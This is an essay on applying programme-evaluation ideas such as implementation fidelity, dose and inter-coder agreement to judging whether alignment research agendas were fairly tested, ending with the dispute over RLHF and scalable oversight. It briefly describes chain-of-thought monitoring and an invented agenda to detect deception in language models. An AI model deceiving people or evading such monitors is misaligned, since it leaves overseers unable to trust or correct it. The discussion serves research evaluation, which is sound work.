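# Measuring implementation fidelity and dose in alignment research agendas

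## Why a stalled agenda cannot be judged by its results alone

An alignment research agenda is a line of work based on a shared idea about how to make AI systems safe, often spanning several papers and organisations. Some agendas stall, going years without a result that would be major progress by the standards of their own plans. A stall may mean that the idea is wrong, or that hardly anyone has tried it. The list of publications can look much the same in both cases, and a funder who guesses wrong will keep paying for an idea that doesn't work or drop one that has barely been tested.

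Implementation science is the study of how organisations put programmes into practice, mostly in health care, education and social services. Evaluators in that field have worried about the same ambiguity for more than forty years. Before counting a disappointing result against the idea behind a programme, they routinely check whether staff ran the programme as designed and how much of it participants received. Alignment researchers have lists of agendas, rough staff counts and plenty of argument about particular ideas, but apparently no established instrument for checking a research agenda in this way. Anyone who wants one has to build it from the two literatures, and it will have no validation studies behind it.

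### Type III error

In statistics, a Type I error is finding an effect that is not there, and a Type II error is missing one that is. Both assume that the experiment carried out the intervention it was meant to test. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) describes a third problem, citing Dobson and Cook's 1980 paper *Avoiding Type III error in program evaluation*. An evaluator who sees no impact and has no record of how staff carried out the programme cannot tell whether the programme itself was bad or was delivered badly.

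A paper on a family programme, *Identification of Implementation Strategies Used for the Circle of Security-Virginia Family Model*, has a definition with an odd and useful word in it. There a Type III error is "correctly rejecting" the effectiveness of an intervention that staff had not adequately implemented. The rejection is correct as far as it goes, because whatever the participants received did nothing for them. The mistake comes one step later, when the evaluator carries the verdict over to the programme on paper, which nobody received. In short, a Type III error is judging an idea by the results of a programme that did not carry it out. (The term has unrelated uses too. For Mitroff and Bonoma, in *A Critique and an Alternate Approach to Evaluation*, the error of the third kind is conducting the wrong experiment, and in *Statistical Conclusion Validity* it is a statistically significant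 result with no practical importance.)

An evaluation of a Chicago parole programme that Dobson and Cook had worked on shows how this happens. *Beyond Random Assignment* (Rezmovic, Cook and Dobson, 1981) describes a design that looks strong on paper. About 1,000 parolees a year were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of help. Some got a private citizen as a personal contact for a year. Others joined the caseload of an ex-offender volunteer, who had 15 to 20 clients for three months at a time, or of a paid paraprofessional, who had 25 to 30 clients for six months.

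*Assessing Treatment Implementation Amid the Slings and Arrows of Reality* (Rezmovic, 1984) reports that the evaluation found no significant differences among the programmes. The evaluation ran from 1977 to 1979 and also covered a service that offered only employment counselling and referrals. When the evaluators then examined how the programmes had operated, they found no formal structure. Volunteers had no set schedule for seeing their clients, and the agencies had no controls to make sure that they met at all. Only 5 percent of the people in the experimental group had worked with a counsellor for five hours a month or more.

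With so little counselling, the evaluation would probably have found no effect whether or not counselling helps ex-offenders. The result therefore neither refutes counselling nor shows that it helps, and after two years of work the question was roughly where it had been before the experiment. The experiment also had other defects. Staff did not always follow the random assignment, and some data collectors made up interviews. The evaluators could not observe or record the counselling sessions, so the 5 percent figure emerged only in later analysis.

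The Chicago case lacks a comparison group that got the full programme. A prison programme in Minnesota comes closer to supplying one. Between 2001 and 2013, the state's prisons ran Moving On, a cognitive-behavioural programme for women, in two distinct periods, one with fidelity to the design and one without. *Importance of Program Integrity* (2015) compares the two. The programme significantly reduced two of the four measures of recidivism (return to crime) in the first period and none in the second. The study was quasi-experimental, and other things may have changed between the periods. Still, someone with good data from only the second period would have wrongly concluded that Moving On could not reduce recidivism.

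### Too weak, or not carried out

The argument applies to whole fields as well as single programmes. In 1983 Frederick Englander surveyed research on employment programmes for offenders and concluded that nothing works. Lattimore and Witte (1985), in *Programs to aid ex-offenders*, replied that the conclusion was premature and raised two separate objections.

One complaint was that many of the programmes were weak even as designed. Work-release schemes put inmates into low-level jobs for short periods, and aid to newly released prisoners lasted six months at most. Prison training, where it existed, might consist of making mailbags or license plates. Nobody should have expected much from these programmes even if staff had delivered every hour on schedule. The other complaint was that even a strong programme does nothing if nobody carries it out, and Englander had not checked whether anyone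 had.

The two complaints require different evidence. An evaluator can settle the second by comparing what staff delivered with what the plan prescribed. Settling the first requires an independent view of how much would have been enough, because the plan itself may have been too small. The same problem can arise in research. An agenda might receive all the money and people its founders asked for and still have too little to test whether the idea was sound.

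Lattimore and Witte also pointed out that employment programmes rest on two claims, that the programme improves a person's position in the labour market and that a better position reduces crime. The surveyed studies could not show which claim had failed. Their remaining concern was low statistical power. They calculated that one randomised study of work release, which followed 281 people, had about a 60 percent chance of missing the modest effect one could reasonably expect.

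Anyone defending a failed idea can say it was never properly tried, and Lattimore and Witte were themselves developing an employment programme for offenders when they wrote. But their argument is not empty, because they described a trial they would accept as a fair test: random assignment, a sample large enough to detect small effects, and separate measures of employment and crime.

### Implementation fidelity and its five elements

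Implementation fidelity is how closely the people running a programme follow what its designers intended. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2007 and found broad agreement that it has five elements.

Adherence and dose are the easiest elements of fidelity to count. Adherence is whether staff deliver the programme as its designers wrote it. Dose, or exposure, is how much of the programme participants receive, in frequency and length, compared with what the designers prescribed. Some writers also include coverage under dose, which is whether everyone who should have received the programme did.

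Quality of delivery is how a teacher, volunteer or staff member does the work. Carroll and colleagues found it more ambiguous than it sounds, because an evaluator needs a benchmark to judge it. The benchmark may be the techniques the programme prescribes or an outside ideal of good delivery, and these can differ.

Participant responsiveness is how far people engage with a programme and think it relevant to them. Older patients, for instance, sometimes skip prescribed drugs on purpose because of side effects or because their symptoms are mild. Carroll and colleagues also apply the concept to the people who deliver a programme. In studies of school health programmes, teachers' opinion of a programme was associated with how closely they followed it.

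The fifth element, programme differentiation, means identifying the features without which a programme will not have its intended effect.

Reviewers disagreed about how to use the five elements of fidelity. Some treated them as alternatives, so that an evaluator could measure just adherence, dose or quality and call the result fidelity. Others wanted to measure all five for a fuller picture. Carroll and colleagues thought both groups had missed that the elements play different roles, and they rearranged them.

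Their framework measures fidelity as adherence, which now includes dose and has four parts: content, coverage, frequency and duration. Their clearest illustration is a residential treatment programme for adolescents with drug and alcohol problems. Staff logged the hours of service they provided, and the evaluators compared the log with the hours in the programme's model. Staff had spent only about half of the required time on the prescribed activities. A poor outcome there would have been evidence about something like a half-length version of the treatment.

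If evaluators count dose as part of adherence, a programme that delivered the right content for half the time can get the same score as one that delivered the wrong content in full. For research, it seems better to keep the older separation, in which adherence measures what people worked on and dose measures how much they worked.

Carroll and colleagues identify four other factors, which they call moderators, that affect fidelity but are not part of its measurement. Two of them, quality of delivery and participant responsiveness, come from the old list. The two new ones are the complexity of the intervention and the support that staff receive, such as manuals, training and feedback. The evidence for the moderators is uneven. On complexity, the review cites a study in which general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. On support,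 Carroll and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether it raises fidelity. Vagueness also makes fidelity harder to measure, because an evaluator has little to compare the delivery with if the designers never said exactly what to do.

Identifying the essential components, the ones that make a programme work, is a separate task from checking whether staff delivered it. An evaluator can ask the designers which parts matter, but Carroll and colleagues prefer component analysis, which compares fidelity data and outcomes across studies of the same intervention to see which parts make a difference. Staff can then adapt the other parts to local conditions without harm, as long as they keep the essential ones. If nobody knows which parts are essential, Carroll and colleagues hold that staff must be faithful to the whole intervention. That rule is awkward for a research agenda, because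 the same plan is hardly ever tried more than once.

Carroll and colleagues presented the framework as a proposal that still needed empirical testing, and it has lasted reasonably well. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* describes it as the most complete framework available at the time. *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people* still used it, but added context and recruitment as moderators and dropped one item, the comprehensiveness of the policy description, partly because the original paper gave no clear guidance on applying it. The delirium paper also cites a review of 20 empirical studies that found the framework effective for measuring fidelity.

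The 2007 review observes that fidelity studies rarely report high fidelity, and some report very poor fidelity. Programmes are normally delivered imperfectly, including, presumably, many of those that succeed. Showing that delivery fell short of the plan is therefore not enough to defend a failed idea. The shortfall has to be large or affect something essential.

### What counts as an agenda, and the units of effort

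Applying this to alignment requires knowing what counts as the "programme". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field into about 70 research agendas and defines an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations in a messy many-to-many relation". A body of work can form an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about its leaders and collaborators. The same person or paper may belong to several agendas. Agendas also vary widely in how much anyone directs them. Arb Research puts Anthropic's very coherent work on circuits at one end and "iterative alignment", the enormous and leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting their outputs, at the other.

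Three examples give an idea of the range:

- Agent foundations is an attempt to get philosophically clear and mathematically precise about notions such as agency, optimisation and decision-making, in the hope that plans for aligning very capable systems can rest on them.
- Debate sets AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge, on the theory that true claims are in the end easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.
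- Chain of thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer, to catch signs of deception or other misbehaviour before they lead to harm.

If a parenting course has thirteen sessions and a manual, a trained observer can compare a videotape of the sessions with the course's design. None of these three agendas has a design that definite, and for the looser ones it is not even obvious whose intentions would count as the design.

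The review gives a good overview of the agendas but is a weak basis for measuring them, as its title indicates. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. One commenter pointed out that the entry on their own group's work listed three outputs under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The review also has a short "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, but it doesn't give reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether an idea failed or people stopped working on it for other reasons.

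Arb Research also estimates staffing for many agendas in full-time equivalents (FTEs), often as a range as wide as 1 to 10. One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount of part-time work split among several people. A person-year is one FTE sustained for one year. If three people work half time on an agenda for four years, its staffing is 1.5 FTEs and it receives six person-years of work.

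FTE is a rate and person-years are a total, but the two are easily confused. An agenda with ten FTE today may have had ten for a decade, or only one until last spring. It would have received 100 person-years in the first case and perhaps a tenth of that in the second, but a survey of current staffing would show ten FTE in both.

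## Turning programme measures into research measures

An evaluator who knew exactly how many person-years had gone into an agenda still could not tell whether anyone had properly tried its idea. A research agenda has no manual to check the work against and no set number of sessions to compare the person-years with. How much work it needs depends on how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody knows beforehand. It also isn't obvious who its recipients are.

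Changes of plan are even harder to score. A teacher who skips half of a curriculum lowers its fidelity, whatever the reason. But a researcher who drops half of a plan after a failed experiment may be doing the job well, and one who sticks to a three-year plan regardless of the results is wasting money.

Some implementation scientists doubt that the usual measures suit the harder cases even in their own field. Mittman (2019), in the *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, argued that the conventional understanding of fidelity, manuals and core components either does not apply to complex health interventions or needs significant redefinition. *Intervention description is not enough*, a study of seven randomised trials, suggests why. In several trials, the number, length and nature of patients' sessions varied enormously, and nobody had specified that variation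 in advance. In one, an independent assessor judged recorded therapy sessions acceptable under one model of cognitive behavioural therapy but not under the model he himself proposed. Two alignment researchers could easily disagree in the same way about whether a paper belongs to an agenda.

Programmes and research therefore differ partly in degree. Evaluators have had to find ways to deal with loosely specified programmes, and some of these also apply to research.

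### A research counterpart for each element

| Element of a programme | Counterpart in research | Record that would show it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Share of the work under the agenda's name that develops or tests its central idea | Papers and project descriptions, coded against a list of core components | Coders must decide what counts as the central idea |
| Dose | People, money, computing power, AI labour and time that went into the agenda | Staff lists, grants, computing bills, start and end dates | Nobody knows how much would have been enough |
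| Quality of delivery | How well people did the work, by standards that do not depend on success | Reviews of methods, shared code, replications | Reviewers usually know how the work turned out |
| Participant responsiveness and coverage | Reach: how many independent groups took up the agenda, and how many of its sub-problems anyone worked on | Authors' affiliations, grant lists, a map of the sub-problems | Groups may stay away because they think the idea is bad |
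| Programme differentiation | Core components: the parts without which nobody is trying the central idea | A dated list that the founders wrote before the results came in | The choice is partly a judgement, and hardly any agenda runs twice |

Implementation science supplies the first column. The other three are proposals, and nobody has validated them against how agendas turned out.

Responsiveness has the loosest counterpart in research. *Putting the Pieces Together* (Berkel, Mauricio and colleagues, 2011) lists the usual indicators of responsiveness, including attendance, satisfaction and whether participants practise at home what they learned. The nearest thing to home practice in research is an outside group spending its own time on one of the agenda's sub-problems. Low reach is ambiguous. If outsiders looked closely at an agenda and concluded that it would fail, their absence is weak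 evidence against the idea, and it would be wrong to count it only as a shortfall in effort. Dose has a milder version of the same problem, because funders give less to ideas they find unpromising.

Adherence can mislead on its own because it is a share. If ten people work on an agenda's central idea and thirty more join to do loosely related work under the same name, adherence falls from 100 percent to 25 percent, even though ten people are still working on the central idea.

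Hours may also be the wrong unit for dose. In *Are ‘hybrid’ interventions inherently self-sabotaging?*, an editorial on complex interventions in health care, Hawe points out that the proportion of staff trained in a programme can predict outcomes better than the time they spend delivering it. An agenda with twenty person-years of work from people who understand its idea has presumably been better tested than one with forty from people who don't, but simply counting person-years would assign the second a higher dose.

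### Strict fidelity or local adaptation

Prevention scientists, who study programmes against problems such as drug use and delinquency, have long disagreed about how to treat changes of plan. Slides from UC San Diego trace the early framing of the dispute to two papers in the same 2004 issue of the journal *Prevention Science*. Elliott and Mihalic argued for strict fidelity. According to Berkel and colleagues, people on that side worry that programmes lose their effect when those delivering them make changes. Designers have tested a particular version of the programme, and an altered version may not work.

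Castro, Barrera and Martinez argued for adapting programmes. A programme designed for one population may be confusing or irrelevant to another, or may conflict with its values, and delivering it faithfully would not solve that problem. They regarded both fidelity and adaptation as essential, and wanted theory to guide the changes and rigorous studies to test them. They suggested hybrid programmes, designed from the start to allow adaptation.

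The evidence on fidelity is mixed. Berkel and colleagues cite a review by Durlak and DuPre that found a significant positive association between fidelity and outcomes in 76 percent of 59 studies. The review also found that adaptation had a positive effect in every study that examined it. Both results can hold if researchers measure adaptation separately instead of treating every departure from the manual as low fidelity.

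In 1987, Blakely and colleagues had raters set aside departures that were simply failures to deliver the programme, then sort the rest into additions and modifications. Additions were associated with better outcomes even after accounting for fidelity, and seemed more common where fidelity was high. Modifications had no significant association with outcomes. In one modification, a community asked the victims of youth crimes only for a written statement about the outcome, instead of having them attend hearings and recommend sentences as the programme required.

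In *Focusing on fidelity* (2020), Toomey and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive on whether adaptations help, harm or make no difference. *A Partnership Among Local Public Health Agencies, Elementary Schools, and a University* describes a childhood obesity initiative in which higher fidelity was not associated with more of the desired outcomes, and some local participants saw close adherence to the guide as inflexible.

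Although none of these studies was about research, the distinction between adding and replacing is still useful here, because a side project that leaves the main work intact threatens a fair test much less than a new project that replaces that work.

### Keeping the function and changing the form

To get around the dispute, Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004) proposed in *Complex interventions* that randomised trials standardise each component's function in bringing about change and let its form vary. This departs from the common assumption that the intervention must look as similar as possible in every place. For example, in Mental Health Link, a trial of shared mental health care, the essential functions included liaison, case discussion, and the review and recall of patients, and they took different forms in different places, according to *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention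 for shared care*.

If victims' statements are meant to give victims a say in the sentence, replacing a court appearance with a letter could be a harmless change of form. But a statement about the outcome of a hearing probably comes too late to affect the sentence, in which case the community removed the function and kept only something that resembled the activity.

People can describe an agenda's function too broadly. If the function is "to improve understanding of AI systems", no change of plan could violate it. A useful description has to be narrow enough to rule out some changes that researchers would be tempted to make.

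*Firm, yet flexible* (Albers, Verweij and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials that show how evaluators handle this when flexibility is part of the design. The first, FICUS, takes place in 16 Swiss intensive care units and tests a programme in which specially trained nurses support the families of critically ill patients. The programme has three core components: building a relationship with the family, holding supportive conversations, and arranging meetings between the family and the medical team. Nurses adjust the number and content of contacts to each family, but they must make at least five contacts, covering all three components, within a set time.

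Nobody knew how much support a family needs, so the FICUS researchers set a hypothesised minimum in advance and accepted that it would limit the nurses' freedom to adapt. The founders of a research agenda could likewise name, at the start, the smallest effort after which they would regard a lack of results as informative. The figure might be wrong, but setting it early would prevent them from choosing it to suit the outcome.

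The second trial, REVERSE, is closer to research. It covers infection control and antibiotic use in 24 European hospitals, and it partly aims to test tailoring, in which each hospital identifies its own obstacles and chooses strategies to overcome them. Because the strategies differ between hospitals, Albers and colleagues assess fidelity by checking the reasoning behind each hospital's choices. A hospital is tailoring if it identifies obstacles ahead of time, matches strategies to them, and adjusts when the obstacles change, but not if it lists strategies without linking them to any obstacle. The researchers also use this matching to measure dose, counting one unit for each newly found obstacle matched with a distinct strategy.

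The evidence will come from documents as well as interviews. Each hospital will report on its decisions thirteen times, for a maximum of 312 reports, and two researchers will assess a quarter of these in duplicate. An alignment group could easily keep a similar log, recording each change of plan and the result that prompted it. An evaluator could then distinguish a group that changes its plan in response to results from one that changes it without such a reason, even when both end up far from the original plan.

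### Core components and Lakatos's hard core

A list of core components resolves much of the conflict between fidelity and adaptation, because the rule from Carroll and colleagues lets staff change anything not on the list. *The FRAME* (Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) sets out a widely used scheme for recording changes to programmes. Under this scheme, a change is fidelity-consistent if it preserves the core elements that make a treatment effective, fidelity-inconsistent if it does not, and "unknown" if neither theory nor evidence shows whether an element is core. The scheme also records when a change happened, who decided on it, why, and whether it was planned or a reaction to an unexpected difficulty.

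The dispute returns when someone has to list the core components. Berkel and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested whether a programme's supposed core components are what makes it work. Albers and colleagues accept that the choice is partly subjective when knowledge is scarce. They recommend setting out the reasoning in a logic model, a diagram of how each part should lead to the result, and revising it as evidence comes in. Leaving the list until later is worse than starting with an imperfect one. The review *Characterizing modifications to the mental health gap action programme (mhGAP) intervention guide* tried to classify changes to a programme for low- and middle-income countries, and had difficulty because nobody had set out which elements were core.

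Hawe's deeper objection is that calling some components core implies that the others don't matter. The editorial discusses a trial that Hampton, Murray and colleagues evaluated in *Understanding the challenges and successes of implementing ‘hybrid’ interventions in healthcare settings*. Hospital wards had to give older patients a booklet, an advice sheet and a video, and could add their own activities to involve patients in their care. Only one of the eight wards added any. The rest kept to the fixed parts, which staff mostly delivered perfunctorily. Hawe thinks every component should have a function in the theory of change, and a component without one perhaps shouldn't be there.

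The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished between a research programme's hard core and its protective belt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a research programme is a sequence of theories with the same hard core, a set of central claims that scientists working within the programme decline to give up. The protective belt consists of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists change when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the hard core is his laws of motion and gravitation. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, astronomers keep the laws and look for another body whose gravity might be pulling it. A programme also has what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints on how to change the belt when it fails.

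Scientists can replace the belt, but they can't do without one. Newton's laws can't predict anything about the night sky without the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. Similarly, an alignment agenda needs a model to experiment on and a way of measuring results, though not any particular one. This answers part of Hawe's objection, since calling a component peripheral only means that something else could do its job, and every job still has to get done.

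Lakatos's hard core consists of claims, whereas core components are pieces of work. An agenda needs a list of both, because a group can profess its central claim for years while nobody does the work that would test it. A group also can't use this distinction to decide when to give up. To judge that, Lakatos asked whether a programme's successive theories predicted new facts and whether some of those predictions came true. He called a programme progressive if it met both conditions and degenerating if it did not, so an agenda could have perfect adherence and still be degenerating.

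### Three changes of plan in an invented agenda

Suppose a group claims that deception looks much the same inside small and large language models, so that a detector trained on small models will also work on large ones. If this is right, it would be useful, because developers may have no known examples of deception from their most capable models to train a detector on. The agenda is invented. Its founders might write down three core components:

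- Researchers obtain small models whose deceptive answers they can identify with confidence.
- They train a detector on the internal activity of these models, meaning the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and not on the text it produces.
- They test the detector on larger models, using known cases of deception there only to score it and never to train it.

The type of detector, the choice of models and the topics of the questions are all open to change.

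In the first year the detectors, which use a simple linear formula, do badly even on small models. At a scheduled review the group decides to replace them with small neural networks and throws out most of its code. This is adaptation, because the new detectors have the same function as the old ones and all three components are intact.

In the second year, the detectors work on small models but fail on large ones. Two weeks before a conference deadline, someone spends an afternoon adding a few hundred examples of deception from each large model to the training data, and accuracy jumps. This is abandonment, because the agenda was supposed to work without such examples. The new detector may be useful, and the group could start a new agenda around it, but work on it no longer tests the original claim. The earlier failure on large models does count against that claim.

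In both cases, the size and type of the change are poor guides to whether it is fidelity-consistent. *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Preventive Intervention Research* describes a traffic-light scheme by Balis and colleagues: green for adjusting language or pictures, yellow for adding or substituting activities, and red for deleting lessons. The new detector is a substitution and the extra training data is an addition, so both would be yellow. Telling them apart requires comparing each with the core components. The haste of the second change is a better warning sign. *Fidelity-consistency and deliberateness of modifications in parenting programs*, a study of 137 changes to parenting programmes, found that changes people made unintentionally or to deal with a difficulty on the spot were more likely to be fidelity-inconsistent than carefully considered ones.

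In the third year the group returns to its original rule. It finds that detectors carry over from small to large models within one developer's family of models, but not between families, and it restricts the agenda to transfer within a family. Under the list as written, this is adaptation, because the group is still doing all three kinds of work and the founders never mentioned families. It would be abandonment if the founders had promised a detector that worked on any developer's models.

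The third change is less comfortable than the first because it narrows the claim itself. The failure between families should stay on record as evidence against the broader version. Lakatos's test also applies here. If the narrower claim correctly predicts that the detector will work on the family's next, larger model, the group has learned something. But if the group only narrows the claim again after each failure, it may end up adhering very closely to an idea that is of no use to anyone.

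### One score or a profile

A funder comparing dozens of agendas would like a single score for each. Implementation scientists build overall scales for programmes, such as the one Ginsburg, Hoben and colleagues (2024) present in *Development and validation of the Overall Fidelity Enactment Scale for Complex Interventions*. A single score also makes it harder for an agenda's supporters to discuss only the element that suits them.

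For research agendas, though, an average can hide whether the idea was actually tried, which matters most. Suppose an evaluator rates adherence, dose, quality and reach from 0 to 1. One agenda gets 0.9 for dose, quality and reach but 0.05 for adherence, because almost everyone working under its name was doing something else. Another gets 0.69 for all four. Both average about 0.69, but the second agenda's idea has had a reasonable trial and the first's has had almost none.

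Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them would catch this, with results of about 0.04 and 0.23. But a product treats a low rating on any element as equally damaging, and some do more damage than others. A very low rating for adherence, dose or quality can void the test however high the other ratings are. Very low adherence means hardly anyone has worked on the idea, a very low dose means there has been too little work to learn from, and very low quality means the experiments could not have detected a success. Low reach does not necessarily void the test, since a single well-funded group can test an idea thoroughly, but it does when nobody has worked on a sub-problem that the whole idea depends on.

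Weights could correct for this, but nobody knows what they should be. Even in implementation science, Berkel and colleagues found that few studies examine more than one element at a time, and only 6 of the 59 studies in Durlak and DuPre's review looked at quality of delivery. There seem to be no such studies of research agendas. The right thresholds are also unknown. Durlak and DuPre saw positive results in programmes with at least 60 percent fidelity, but those were prevention programmes, and there is no reason to expect the figure to hold for mathematics or machine learning.

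A profile is the more honest choice. It rates each element separately as low, moderate or high, with the reason, and records whether anyone has tried each core component. FICUS uses the same three bands, and one of its measures guards against averaging because a family's contacts rate as high only if there are at least five and they represent all three core components. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that nobody can meaningfully claim high fidelity for any programme that lacks its essential elements.

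The profile also needs an "unknown" rating, separate from "low". Otherwise a group that kept no records would look like one that had received no money, and could blame its stalled progress on low effort that nobody can verify. Evaluators should also decide which ratings invalidate the test before they see the results, or they will be tempted to find a disqualifying gap in implementation whenever they regret a failure.

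A funder reading the profile of the agenda that scored 0.05 for adherence would have no new reason to reject its idea, but would have good reason to ask why the people funded to test it mostly did something else.

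## Measuring adherence: did the work test the central idea?

To learn what people did under an agenda's name, someone has to read what they produced and classify it. Critics of alignment research often do this informally, and their answers depend heavily on who is reading. Social scientists typically address this problem by having two people classify the same texts separately and reporting how far they agree. The procedure below does the same for research agendas. Its parts are standard, but nobody seems to have used it for this purpose, so the details are open to revision.

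### Coding an agenda's outputs

1. Write down the central idea in a sentence or two, with its core components, using the founders' own early statements where they exist. The wording has to be narrow enough that some work under the agenda's name could fall outside it.
2. List the outputs. Before reading any of them, decide what period the list covers, where it comes from and what counts as one output. A paper, its revised version and the blog post announcing it should count once. Failed experiments belong on the list too, though they are hard to find.
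3. Give the list to two coders who do not work on the agenda. Without consulting each other, they label each output core, supporting or unrelated.
4. Report the share of outputs that are core, which is the agenda's adherence, and how far the coders agreed before they discussed their differences.

An output is core if it develops or tests the central idea, supporting if it provides something a test will need, and unrelated if it does neither. In the invented agenda about detecting deception, an experiment that trains a detector on small models and tries it on large ones is core. Software for recording the internal activity of large models is supporting. A detector trained and tested on the same large model may be useful, but it is unrelated because it doesn't show whether detectors carry over from small models to large ones.

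For doubtful cases, coders can ask whether a different result would have changed anyone's confidence in the central idea itself. Proofs and counterexamples count as results here. A result that bears only on a prerequisite the agenda shares with its rivals does not test the central idea. The deception agenda, like many others, would have to stop if nobody could record a large model's internal activity, but being able to record it is no reason to think that detectors carry over.

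"Supporting" is the label most open to abuse, because with enough intermediate steps, anything that makes AI models more capable supports every agenda that needs capable models. A sensible limit is to accept the label only if the output is one step away from a test of the idea and its authors named that test when they produced the output.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who label papers at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

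kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose they code 20 papers and, to keep the arithmetic short, use only two categories, core and not core.

| | Coder B: core | Coder B: not core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: core | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Coder A: not core | 3 | 8 | 11 |
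| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 14 of the 20 papers, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each coder calls 9 papers core, or 45 percent. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say "core" with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and both would say "not core" with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39.

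That kappa is too low to rely on, and the adherence figures alone would hide the problem. Both coders report 45 percent, even though they agree on only half of the 12 papers that at least one of them called core. Depending on how the disputes are resolved, adherence could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, so an agenda that received 40 person-years would have an effective dose (dose multiplied by adherence) of 12 to 24 person-years. Twenty papers are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. By the usual large-sample approximation, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.8.

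The coders should then look at the six disputed papers, tighten the definitions and code a fresh batch. If they still can't agree, the founders probably never said clearly what the idea was, which a funder would want to know.

Kappa can be low for very coherent agendas even when coders agree on most papers. Suppose both coders call 18 of the 20 papers core, and each calls a different one of the other two not core. They agree on 90 percent of the papers, but because nearly everything is core, chance agreement is 90.5 percent and kappa is slightly below zero. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole table of the coders' classifications along with kappa.

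### Three proposals for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Three proposals for it were circulating around 2018.

In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate what the person and the copies produced together, and repeat the process with this better assistant. The hope is that if imitating a careful person is safe, a large team of imitators can be more capable and still safe.

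Geoffrey Irving proposed debate. In its recursive form, two AI debaters narrow their dispute until they reach a point simple enough for a human judge to check.

In recursive reward modelling, an approach associated with Jan Leike, people evaluate a system's outputs and a second model learns to predict their evaluations. Those predictions serve as the reward for training the system. The trained system then helps people evaluate a more capable one. For instance, someone judging a machine-written novel might have one assistant check the plot for contradictions and another summarise the chapters.

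All three need a way to train a model on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides one. People compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF alone is limited by the raters' ability to tell good outputs from bad.

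### Was RLHF part of the agenda?

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that whatever theoretical merits the three proposals had were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering that their proposers went on to do, which was mainly RLHF. That work began with simple behaviours in toy environments and led to InstructGPT, OpenAI's language model for following instructions. Ngo sees little in those papers that a far-sighted person trying only to make AI more capable would have done differently. For example, the case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers all added RLHF because it performed better. The proposers had presented RLHF as a first step towards something more principled, but Ngo thinks the next step essentially never came. He knows of only two more principled attempts at scalable oversight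 inside OpenAI, and neither got very far.

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He writes that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper difficulties that amplification was meant to address. He also argues that no one could have built the more elaborate methods first, since they all involve learning from expensive feedback. He planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year, and says both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and go on to debate, but his team finished its first RLHF project on language models only in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano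 took over the team, which polished the method until it seemed ready for products and also began work on simple tasks in which people needed AI help with the parts. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, added a methodological reason in a comment on Ngo's post. He argued that researchers need RLHF as a baseline because, if they went straight to debate and it seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the arguing had helped or whether the human labels alone would have done as well. Ngo replied that asking only whether a method works yields very little information, and that people could learn a great deal from studying debate without that goal in mind.

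Much of the wider dispute is about whether RLHF sped up the development of dangerous AI, which is separate from adherence. On whether the RLHF papers tested the central idea, the two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Christiano claims that the papers removed an obstacle to testing amplification and debate, which is what "supporting" means, not that they tested either. If RLHF had failed, all three proposals would have been in trouble, but its success was no evidence that a team of imitators stays safe or that honest debaters win. The early papers therefore count as supporting.

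The later product work is harder to classify. Once the team had shown that the method worked on language models, refining it further did not obviously bring a test of amplification closer. Christiano himself warns against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and asks for an argument that a given piece of research addresses an important failure. A strict coder would call InstructGPT unrelated to amplification and a lenient one might call it supporting, but the adherence figure would be the same because it counts only core work.

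In the same comments, Ngo suggests a classification similar to these codes. Type 1 research aims directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 aims to produce more type 1, type 3 aims to produce more type 2, and so on. He puts the theory of amplification in type 1 and Christiano's work at OpenAI in type 2. Scaling up language models so that people like Christiano would have better ones to study is type 3. Ngo calls the scheme blunt, but it shows why a one-step limit on "supporting" is worth having, because each step in a longer chain can sound reasonable to the people working on it even if the chain never leads to type 1 research.

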